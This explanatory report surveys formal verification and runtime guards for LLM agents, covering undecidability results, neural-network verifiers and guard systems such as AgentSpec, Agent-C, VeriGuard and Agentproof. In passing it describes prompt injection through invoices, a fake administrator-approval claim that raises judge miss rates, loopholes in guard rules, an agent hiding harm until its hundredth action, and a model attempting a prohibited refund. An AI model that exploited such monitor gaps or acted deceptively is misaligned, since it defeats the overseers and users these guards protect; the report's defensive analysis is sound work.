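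Proof is more common for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Developers often pay for it even when no regulator requires it. The programs are short, anyone can attack them, and stolen money is hard to recover. Park, Zhang and Roșu (2020), in *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract*, verified a contract that collects deposits for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They checked the compiled code so that they would not have to trust the compiler, and found several critical faults, some caused by hidden compiler bugs.

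Money can be stolen even when the contract that holds it has no flaws. In February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page its staff used to approve transfers. The staff signed what they thought was a routine payment. The contract accepted their signatures, as its code required, which gave the thieves control of the funds.

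### Rules for AI and for autonomy

The European Union's AI Act applies to many kinds of work and decides which uses are high-risk mainly by their purpose. Examples include managing critical infrastructure, screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Providers of high-risk systems must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable data
- keep technical documents and automatic logs
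- make human oversight possible, including a way to stop the system
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and security.

They must also test the system against measures and thresholds they chose beforehand. The Act does not require formal verification, and its mention of "probabilistic thresholds" suggests its drafters expected statistical evidence.

Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. A general payments assistant would probably not be high-risk under the Act, even if it could empty its user's bank account.

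The Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, based on a training computation threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) argues that this measure misses agents that gain much of their ability from computation while they run. He would instead regulate agents by how many actions they take in a row without human involvement. He is mainly concerned with catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, where real-world testing could itself cause irreversible harm.

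In its simplest form, his rule extends autonomy one action at a time. If experience shows that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions has a very low risk, a regulator may treat sequences of *T* actions as low-risk and allow them. For example, an agent could take 100 actions after good evidence that runs of up to 99 have a very low risk. The rule's main practical advantage is that a regulator can count actions without observing their effects everywhere in the world.

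Knight Capital illustrates Osogami's point. Most of its 4 million trades would have looked ordinary individually, and the damage came from the sequence. A limit on consecutive actions would have stopped the program early.

The proposal is weaker when a single action can cause the harm. Osogami assumes that developers will identify and exclude harmful actions in advance, but a routine transfer can be ruinous when the account is nearly empty. The count also depends on what qualifies as one action. An agent that writes a script and runs it has taken two actions, even if the script places a thousand orders. Ninety-nine safe actions are also poor evidence about an agent that is waiting to cause harm on the hundredth, a kind of deception that Osogami himself describes. A limit on the number of actions would be useful alongside a limit on harm, such as the cap on daily transfers, but it can't replace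 one.

### When the stakes are high and proof is out of reach

Under the risk formula, a larger consequence calls for more evidence, whether or not anyone can produce it. If a company raises the payments assistant's cap from 500 dollars to 5 million, it has good reason to want a proof that the assistant will pay only genuine invoices. But the proof is no easier to produce, because the language model is the same and "genuine" is just as hard to define.

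A regulator in this position can narrow the use until the worst outcome is tolerable. Utah did this with its short list of acne treatments, and a bank could do it by keeping the cap at 500 dollars. Narrowing works because it reduces the consequence directly, and a simple program can often enforce the limit. However, the agent then does less. An assistant with a low cap can't pay a large invoice, even if the invoice is genuine.

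Another option is to require a person's approval for each action that could do serious harm. This suits decisions that are rare and easy to judge. A physician who spends six hours a day on approvals, at two minutes each, can review at most 180 prescriptions, and an agent can produce far more. People who approve faster tend to pay less attention. Approval also fails when the person sees false information, as Bybit's staff did, so the screen that describes the action needs as much protection as the action itself.

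The regulator can also refuse, as the draft aviation standard in effect does above level C. Refusal is easiest to defend when the existing system already works well, as it does for flight controls. At a nuclear site, refusing a robot may mean sending a person to look at the barrels. A robot that sometimes mistakes water for a leak could still be the safer inspector if it can only look and report.

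## Is it possible to verify everything an LLM agent might do?

A regulator who falls back on allowing only narrow uses, requiring human approval or refusing permission is assuming that proof is not feasible. For LLM agents, people usually defend that assumption with four arguments: no algorithm can predict what every program will do, the neural network is too large to analyse, the agent has too many possible courses of action, and nobody can write a complete specification for open-ended work. People often treat these as one argument, but they rule out different things. The first, for instance, applies to all software, including simple programs such as spreadsheet macros.

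### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. Suppose someone had a checker that was always right. A programmer could use it to write a program *G*, which takes another program's code as its input and follows two steps:

1. Run the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own code.
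2. If the answer is "stops", loop forever. If the answer is "never stops", stop.

When *G* is given its own code, it loops forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and it stops if the answer is "never stops". The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that any property of program behaviour is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, a simple algorithm can decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

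### A gatekeeper for programs

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies these ideas to an AI assistant that writes programs. A gatekeeper reads each program and decides whether it may run. Every decision needs finite evidence that a machine can check, though the gatekeeper may search for that evidence as long as it likes. He considers three rules, one at a time:

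- **Safety:** the program never performs a forbidden operation, which he calls opening the safe.
- **Confidentiality:** the program publishes the same output whichever of two values a secret has.
- **Response:** the program eventually gives a valid answer to every request.

The proof for safety uses a program with the plan "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". The puzzle can be any computation, and the program opens the safe only if the computation finishes, so the program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A gatekeeper that could confirm the safety of every safe program could therefore also confirm that any endless computation never stops. Running a computation that does stop is enough to show that it stops, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

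Violations of the safety rule are easier to confirm than compliance. If a program opens the safe at step 4,000, anyone can confirm it by running the program for 4,000 steps. But if the safe stays closed for 4,000 steps, that doesn't show what will happen at step 4,001.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Yes | No |
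| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

Confidentiality is harder to verify because it requires comparing two runs of the program with different secrets. If one run has published a number and the other has published nothing, the program may be leaking the secret, or the second run may only be slower. Response requires that every request eventually get an answer. A request that is still waiting may be answered later, and answering one request doesn't show that the next will be answered.

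A single short program can be hard to judge too. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unresolved when he wrote in November 2026. A proof of the conjecture would show that the program never opens the safe, so the difficulty here is an ordinary unsolved problem in mathematics.

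He also shows how to write, for any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program, a safe program that the gatekeeper can't approve. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and opens the safe if it finds any. Finding such evidence would mean the gatekeeper had approved an unsafe program, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code.

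In practice, a gatekeeper doesn't need to determine whether every program is safe. It must accept the programs people need and reject all unsafe ones, but it may also reject some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet these requirements and always reach a decision if and only if some decidable set of programs contains every program it must accept and none that it must reject. Linux already takes this approach with small programs that extend its kernel. A verifier accepts the ones it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

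### What a time limit changes

Operators normally limit how long a program may run, and a limit makes all three rules decidable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

Reading the code would be faster than running it in the sandbox for many programs, but no checker can be both much faster than the sandbox and correct about every program. To prove this, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well before the time limit, the program still has time to do this. Such a program can be very short, because its length grows only with the number of digits in the limit.

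He tried this on eight checkers, with eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

Limited memory has a similar effect. A program with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) states, so it must stop or return to an earlier state within that many steps. The question is therefore decidable, but in the worst case a checker needs about that many steps, and a laptop has billions of bits of memory.

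These results concern the worst case. To measure how often problems arise in ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

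Long delays before a violation were therefore rare unless someone built them into the program. However, random instructions are a poor imitation of code from a language model, and an attacker would choose the delay deliberately. The confidentiality test also rejected a few harmless programs at every test length, because their two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds.

### One agent is not every program

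As with open multi-agent systems, these theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but not a proof in a particular one. For example, they do not prevent an operator from proving whether a specific payments assistant can exceed its daily cap.

The theorems matter more when an agent writes and runs code, because a gatekeeper then receives unfamiliar programs. An attacker who controls some of the agent's input may have influenced those programs.

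Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action, given an arbitrary input, is "mathematically equivalent to the Halting Problem". Their proof assumes that a perfect verifier exists and gives it an agent instructed to ignore everyone else, simulate a certain machine, and delete the system's files only if the machine halts. The verifier would have to solve the halting problem to judge every such agent.

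The proof holds for a verifier that must judge every agent, if the agents follow such instructions perfectly and have unlimited time and memory. One fixed agent could also be unpredictable in this sense if it could run any program written into its input. That premise has some theoretical support. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a proof that softmax transformers, the usual kind, are Turing-complete, meaning they can perform any computation given unlimited resources.

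A deployed agent has a limited context window and disk, and usually a limited budget, so predicting its actions is decidable, though it may take a great deal of computation. An operator may not need the prediction. For example, an operator doesn't need to predict whether an agent would try to delete the system's files if it has no means of doing so.

Under stated assumptions, 30,000 test runs without a failure support an upper bound on an agent's failure rate, whether or not the general verification problem is decidable. Shi and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify an agent's risk in advance. Their example of an agent with permission to read email is more persuasive. The agent may use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password reset links, so the same tool call can be acceptable or harmful depending on its purpose.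 This problem is unrelated to halting, because it would arise even for an agent that took one step and stopped.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that AGI can never have a lasting, verified guarantee of safety. He defines AGI as a system that can perform any computation and can keep modifying itself without restriction.

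Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though checking it may take too long to be practical. But he shows that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. This is because, as with Pérez-Acle's safe, a system could be built to "solve this puzzle, then remove the safety rule". He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its safety guarantee.

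That conclusion is too strong for systems designed for verification. Suppose a company replaces the language model in its payments assistant every month but never changes the code that enforces the cap. The assistant's behaviour keeps changing, but a proof about the cap remains valid. Gumbau Mezquita counts restrictions like this as a sacrifice of generality, which is true under his definition. The sacrifice matters only if useful systems need unrestricted self-modification, and his theorems don't address whether they do.

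He also argues that only another general intelligence could supervise a general intelligence, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. Proof checking is a counterexample for at least some kinds of supervision. Lean's kernel, bugs aside, can check a proof without being as capable as the AI system that found it.

### How hard are transformers to analyse?

Another argument concerns the neural network that makes the agent's decisions. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a basic question about transformers, the type of network behind current language models: whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects sequences of symbols accepts at least one. Checking whether any input can trigger a forbidden output is a problem of this kind.

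Sälzer and colleagues studied encoders, which read a sequence without generating one, and proved that the question is undecidable for an idealised version. Their proof uses a puzzle in which the player fills a triangular grid of any size with square tiles, starting with one given tile, ending with another, and following rules about which tiles may be neighbours. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether this is possible. For each set, they construct a transformer that accepts a sequence only if it describes a correct tiling, so an algorithm that answered their question would also decide whether each puzzle can be solved.

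The idealised encoder can read sequences of any length and calculate with ever more digits. It also uses hardmax attention, which gives weight only to the best-matching positions in the sequence, while real models normally use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their undecidability result holds for softmax.

Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and this restriction makes the question decidable. In some cases it is still NEXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in a time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. No algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the instance's size.

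Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that verification is even harder for a related model. Some small transformers accept only extremely long inputs, whose length grows like 2 to the power 2ᴺ. When *N* is 10, that number has 309 digits.

No deployed model can read an input of that length, and limiting the length always makes the question decidable. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the units in which it reads text, still has about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. That is too many to test one by one, so any practical proof has to cover huge groups of inputs at once. The hardness results show that no method can do this efficiently for every transformer, but they don't rule out a proof for a particular one.

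### What network verifiers can do

The usual way to cover a group of inputs is to calculate limits on each part of the network, one layer at a time. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 that computes

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5),

and suppose *y* must never exceed 0.8. The first part is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so *y* is at most 1. This isn't enough for a proof, because the calculation ignores the fact that both parts depend on the same *x*. Splitting the range into pieces fixes the problem.

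| Range of *x* | First part is at most | Second part is at least | So *y* is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The limit now holds in every piece, which proves the property. The best tools calculate tighter limits and choose their splits carefully, but a large network may need so many pieces that the tool runs out of time.

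A yearly competition compares these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main part of the 2026 contest. Most questions concerned local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. The table shows four of the benchmarks.

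| Networks | Parameters | What the tool had to prove or disprove | Settled by the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Variations of a sentence with the same meaning stay in the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets ten requirements | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by at most 1/255 does not change the label | 123 of 200 |
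| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one and all of 150,528 input values slightly does not change the label | 18 of 18 |

The "settled" cases include those where a counterexample was found. For the sentence classifiers, the property held in 418 cases and failed in 662. A separate language model first turned the sentences into lists of numbers, and the proofs covered only the small classifier that received those numbers.

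VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition. Kimi K2, an open language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many. The transformers in the competition are an even less encouraging comparison, because they had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

Another tool, ACT, scored 200 out of 200 on those transformers. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported success would rarely lose points. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

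Researchers have also begun to analyse real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The checks test whether the model's choice of next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. At the main setting, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. An earlier version had certified 54%, but some of its certificates were wrong, so the researchers widened the safety margin until the errors in their tests disappeared. Because they chose the margin by testing, the certificates are good evidence of robustness but not strict proof.

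The tools are improving quickly, and AI is speeding up the work. Claude Opus 4.8 built most of Vibecheck, the program that came second in the competition, over two months under the direction of two researchers. The tools may soon be able to verify the same kinds of property in larger networks.

Those properties differ greatly from the ones an operator of an LLM agent needs to verify. The collision-avoidance networks have five numerical inputs that describe the aircraft's state, so engineers can state requirements in terms of those inputs, but nobody can state the privacy rule in terms of an invoice's tokens. A proof that one email stays harmless under tiny numerical changes also wouldn't cover an email with different wording. Verifying a larger model doesn't solve either problem.

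### Too many possible actions

An agent's freedom to choose its own actions creates a different kind of explosion. With 20 tools and 50 steps, the number of possible tool sequences is

20⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁵.

A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need more than 10³⁸ times the age of the universe to check them all. That estimate excludes the arguments that the agent passes to each tool. A single transfer of up to 500 dollars, counted in cents, multiplies the number of possible sequences by 50,000.

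An engineer can verify some properties without listing every sequence. To check the payments assistant's revocation rule, the engineer needs to know only whether the user has revoked access and whether the assistant has sent anything since. This requires three states: access is active, access is revoked, or the rule is broken. The 20 tools fall into those that send something and those that don't. Each of the 10⁶⁵ sequences is a path through these three states, so a model checker can cover them all immediately.

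This is called abstraction, and it also helps with state explosion. It allows the language model to choose any tool at any moment, so it needs no information about how the language model chooses. It can therefore prove only what remains true whatever the language model does. If the assistant can send email after access ends, the checker will find a path to the broken state. The proof succeeds only if something outside the language model blocks that path.

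The daily cap works in much the same way, since it depends only on the recipient, the day and the total so far. The number of steps doesn't matter as long as each transfer leaves the total within the cap.

Abstraction is much less useful for proving that the assistant will settle the invoices. An abstraction that lets the language model choose any tool also lets it open the same inbox fifty times, so the checker will always find a run in which the assistant pays nobody. Ruling out that run requires facts about how the model makes decisions, which the abstraction leaves out.

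An abstraction that records only the names of the tools also fails when the rule depends on content. In Shi and colleagues' example, one agent summarises meeting notes and another collects password reset links, but both read email and then write text, so the abstraction represents them identically. An engineer could add a state for "has read private data" and forbid all email after that point, but then the assistant couldn't send an invoice query to a supplier after reading the invoice.

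Pérez-Acle's experiments give a rough idea of how many safe models a crude abstraction can reject. He took every possible model of a simple type and accepted it as safe only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. This test never accepted an unsafe model, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For a similar test of confidentiality, the acceptance rate fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These figures can't be applied to a real agent, because the models are toys and a better abstraction would accept more of them. Still, an agent designed to pass such a test would have to do without whatever the rejected safe models could do.

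### Work without a complete specification

Even a perfect verifier would need a specification to check the agent's behavior against. A complete specification may exist for a narrow job, as it nearly does for file compression. The instruction "Settle this month's invoices" has no such specification, because the user hasn't decided what should happen in every possible case.

Suppose a supplier writes that its bank account has changed. The message may be genuine or fraudulent, and how much checking it needs depends on the amount, the supplier's history and how urgently the supplier needs the money. The user could write a rule for this case, but another supplier might then ask for half the payment now and half after a repair. Each new rule can be precise, but the list has no natural end, and translating the rules into logic can introduce further errors.

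The undecidability results leave all of this out. Pérez-Acle assumes that the rules and the available tools never change. In his model, the forbidden operation is one recognisable event, any valid number counts as an answer, however unhelpful, and every program is either permitted or forbidden, with no room for disagreement. Exact verification fails even under these conditions, and in real work people must also decide what the rules should be. He illustrates this problem with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, in stories that often depend on what counts as harm.

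The world also changes after someone writes the specification. A government may ban payments to a company that was a lawful supplier last week. Engineers can handle some changes by making the rule refer to information that people update. The rule "Pay only accounts on the current approved list" and its proof can stay the same while the list changes every day. The usefulness of the proof then depends on whoever maintains the list keeping it accurate.

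A more capable AI system could suggest cases that the user had overlooked or predict what the user would decide, but a prediction can be wrong, and the user may not have a settled opinion until the case arises. Faster computers don't solve this problem, so it is a more lasting obstacle than the size of the network. However, this is an observation about people and their work that nobody has proved as a theorem.

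Human work has never been completely specified either. A company can employ an accountant without specifying every decision she should make, because it can rely on her experience, on audits and on limits to what she may sign. Some of those limits are precise enough to prove that an agent obeys them, even though the job as a whole is too imprecise for such a proof.

### Which claims hold up?

| Claim | Verdict |
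| --- | --- |
| No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it is safe | True in principle, if nothing limits time or memory |
| No checker can be right about every program and also much faster than running it | True in principle, even with a time limit |
| Nobody can prove useful properties of how a large language model makes decisions | True in practice in 2026, mainly because of the size of the models and the lack of precise properties |
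| An agent has too many possible action sequences to verify | True if someone has to list them, but overstated for rules that depend on a few recorded facts |
| Predicting an LLM agent is equivalent to the halting problem | Overstated, because real agents have limited resources |
| A general AI system can never have a lasting proof of safety | Overstated, unless "general" means free to change everything about itself |
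| Nobody can completely specify open-ended work | Probably true, and better computers would not change it |

An LLM agent with open-ended work therefore can't be completely verified, mainly because its work has no precise specification. An agent with a narrow, precisely defined job may not have this problem, but no current tool can analyze its language model well enough to prove that it always does the job correctly. The revocation rule has neither problem, because it is precise and needs only a three-state check if something outside the model can stop the assistant from sending.

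## Which properties of an LLM agent can be proved?

A runtime guard can stop the assistant from sending after the user revokes access, and engineers can keep the guard small enough to prove correct. They prove only that the guard blocks every forbidden action, whatever series of actions the model proposes and whenever it proposes them.

The proof for the daily cap is short. The guard keeps a total for each recipient and day, starting at zero, and allows a transfer of *v* only if

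spent + *v* ≤ *c*.

The statement "spent ≤ *c*" is true at the start. The guard allows a transfer only if the new total is at most *c*, and a blocked transfer leaves the total unchanged, so the statement is an invariant. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds even if an attacker takes control of the agent by hiding instructions in an invoice (prompt injection).

The invariant can hold even when the assistant exceeds its 500-dollar cap. If the model proposes a transfer of −1,000 dollars, the guard subtracts 1,000 from the total and the bank ignores the request, so the assistant can then send 1,500 dollars. The guard has to reject negative amounts, and engineers have to prove that the total matches the money sent.

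### What a guard can enforce

Ray asked which rules a guard can enforce exactly, if it acts before each action and nobody can undo an action. To enforce a rule exactly, the guard must prevent every violation, whatever the model proposes, and must not interfere if all the agent's proposals comply. Without the second requirement, a guard could succeed by blocking everything.

He proved that a guard can do this only for safety properties, and only if it can recognise from the actions so far which next action would break the rule. The guard may keep records, such as running totals, and consult a fixed set of yes-or-no facts that the theorem assumes are correct.

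If both conditions hold, the guard blocks each action that would complete a violation. Conversely, if a rule is not a safety property, then by definition some endless run breaks it even though at every step the run could still have gone on to obey it. The guard therefore has no reason to block any single action, so it allows the whole run.

The cap and the revocation rule both qualify. With 300 dollars already sent and a cap of 500, the guard allows a transfer of 200 and blocks one of 250. To enforce revocation, the guard only has to record whether the user has revoked access.

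"Every payment is eventually confirmed" does not qualify. The guard can't undo a payment that is never confirmed, and blocking the payment would interfere with an assistant that was about to confirm it. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment and release it together with the confirmation, but Ray's guard has to allow or block it immediately.

A guard can enforce a similar safety property: the assistant makes no new payment until it has confirmed the previous one, so at most one payment is unconfirmed at any time. A one-minute deadline is also a safety property, but it is harder to enforce because the guard can block actions but can't prevent the deadline from passing. Developers may do better to provide a single tool whose ordinary code makes the payment and sends the confirmation.

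### When the rule needs a judge

The privacy rule is a safety property too, but checking it requires recognising personal data. In practice, a second language model acts as the judge and gives each email a score, and the guard blocks emails that score above a threshold. The judge makes mistakes, so engineers can at best limit how often it misses a violation.

Ray uses conformal calibration. Engineers collect emails that people have labeled as violations, score them, and set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. If future violations are like those in the sample, this limits the average chance of a miss. For a task with up to *H* emails and an acceptable total risk of *δ*, he sets the limit for each email at *δ*/*H*.

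The method needs a fairly large sample of known violations. With *n* of them, it can't certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1) unless it blocks everything. Limiting the total risk to 5% over 20 emails means allowing 0.25% per email, which requires at least 399 known violations.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks, calibrating on half of the data at a time. At a target of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked every instruction. Each half contained only 17 or 18 attacks, which is too few to certify 5% however good the judge is.

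Attackers can weaken the guarantee further. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text the judges saw, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to *η*, the limit on the total risk becomes

*δ* + *Hη*.

Over 20 emails, an increase of five percentage points is enough to make this limit useless. Ray's attacks show that *η* can be large, but not how large it can get.

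### Rules that a program can analyse in advance

A mistake in a rule can mean that it never forbids anything, so engineers would like a program to check for this before the agent starts work. Ray proved that no program can do this for every rule that can increase, decrease and test for zero two counters with no upper limit, such as two account balances. Rules with two such counters can imitate any computer program, so an algorithm that could check all of them would solve the halting problem.

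Caps and quotas are easier to analyse because their counters only go up. Once a total passes 500 dollars, its exact value no longer matters, so the analysis can treat all higher totals as one state. It can also track just one recipient, since one recipient's total never affects another's. For this class of rules, an algorithm can answer the question using memory polynomial in the length of the rules, though it may take a long time. The class includes the revocation rule and rules such as "authenticate before access". It excludes rules that compare one counter with another, because the difference between two rising counters can go down.

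Undecidability affects only this advance analysis. During a run, the guard for a rule about balances just has to add, subtract and compare.

### From single actions to whole histories

Guards for LLM agents differ in how much of a run they consider when making each decision. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives developers a small language for rules that apply to one proposed action. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before any transfer (the trigger), the system tests whether the recipient is a verified family member (the check) and, if not, asks the user to approve the transfer (the response). Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or ask the model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider guarantees nothing about what happens next, because the model then makes the decision again.

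The researchers tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs Python code, giving it 750 risky requests, 30 of each of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. Of the 89 programs the rules did not flag, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested fault. Excluding those 58 raises the rate to 91%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so this is weak evidence of how well the rules would catch unfamiliar ones. When the model OpenAI o1 wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87% of the risky code.

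AgentSpec includes no proof that a check recognises what its name suggests. A check for destructive commands might look for "rm", the usual command for deleting files, and miss a program that deletes them another way.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. Agent-C records every tool call and its result, and can look up facts in the tools' databases. When the model writes a new call, Agent-C translates the rules, the history and the call into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether such a formula can be true, then checks whether the call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to write something else. Agent-C can reject a single argument while an open model is still writing the call, but with a closed model it has to request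 a new call.

The tests used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. One rule requires the agent to identify a customer before opening an order. Agent-C enforces this by checking that an earlier search for the customer's email address succeeded and that the customer it found owns the order.

| Model | Guard | Calls and runs conforming to the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
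| GPT-5 | None | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% |
| Open models, average | None | 37.8% |
| Open models, average | AgentSpec | 82.3% |
| Open models, average | Agent-C | 100% |

A guard that blocks every violating call should score 100%, so that result mainly confirms that the software works. The scores without a guard are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the wrong account even though its instructions prohibited it.

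The published formula for that refund rule is weaker than the rule itself. The rule requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the formula accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card", whoever owns the card. Unless the refund tool checks ownership, Agent-C would approve a refund to someone else's gift card and still count the run as fully compliant.

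### Proving the guard's code

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies proof to the code that makes the decision. A language model turns a request in plain English into a Python function and a contract, which states what must be true before and after the function runs. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, tests the function, and passes it to Nagini, a program that tries to prove that the function meets its contract. If the proof fails, the language model revises the code or the contract and tries again.

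While the agent is running, a separate language model call extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text. If it extracts 5,000 dollars as 500, the proved function will approve a payment it should reject. A guard that takes the amount directly from a structured tool call avoids this problem.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against four kinds of attack, including hidden instructions and false entries in the agent's memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. But a simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack. When the researchers added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, the success rate reached zero before they added the proof. The proof may matter for inputs outside the benchmark, but these results aren't evidence that it does.

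A language model also writes the contract, so the user has to check it. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a policy as formal rules in Lean. It then writes a checking program for each rule and a proof that the program gives the right verdict in every case, so people need to review only the formal rules. The guarantee still depends on extracting the right values from the agent's output.

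### Checking a workflow before it runs

Many developers limit an agent's choices with a workflow graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a tool call or a person's approval, and its edges are the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs from software written with four common frameworks and checks every path before the agent starts.

The program checks whether a payment can be made without human approval by deleting all the approval steps and looking for a path that still reaches the payment tool. For rules about order, it searches every combination of a node and a stage in the rule. There are finitely many combinations, so the result covers runs of any length.

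The 18 workflows were built for the test and deliberately included typical mistakes, so the results don't show how common such faults are in practice. Five had structural faults, such as a loop with no exit, and ten failed a rule requiring human approval, though some of those ten did low-risk work that arguably needed no approval. The approval check was lenient, because a workflow passed if it had a human step anywhere, even on a path that payments never take. A stricter check of the paths themselves is optional.

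Agentproof also has to identify which steps involve a person. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, it checks whether the step's name contains "human", so it would miss a step called "manager_approval".

One example rule, meant to require approval for software deployments, has a more serious flaw. Its formula, "if deploy, then eventually approve", allows the approval to come after the deployment. Agentproof interprets "eventually" as "before the next deployment", so a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval also passes.

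The method works best on workflows with few choices. If the graph has a single step where the model can pick any tool, almost every sequence of tools is possible, so little can be proved. The graph also leaves out the tools' arguments, so Agentproof can't check the daily cap.

### Limiting the chance of harm

Some dangers build up over several harmless-looking steps. A household robot that turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel has not yet broken a rule against leaving the stove unattended for ten minutes. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) estimates how likely such a violation is before it happens. It describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs. In the stove example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 moves from the starting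 state (16.8%). A probabilistic model checker uses these figures to calculate the chance that the rest of the run will stay safe, and the system warns if that chance is too low.

ProbGuard was tested in seven simulated driving scenarios, with a driving system that did not use a language model. When it was set to warn at a 30% chance of staying safe, its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, with no false alarms. At 70%, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. With a household agent run by GPT-4o-mini, the share of unsafe outcomes fell from 40.6% to 14.1% when ProbGuard prompted the model to reconsider, and to 2.6% when it stopped the agent.

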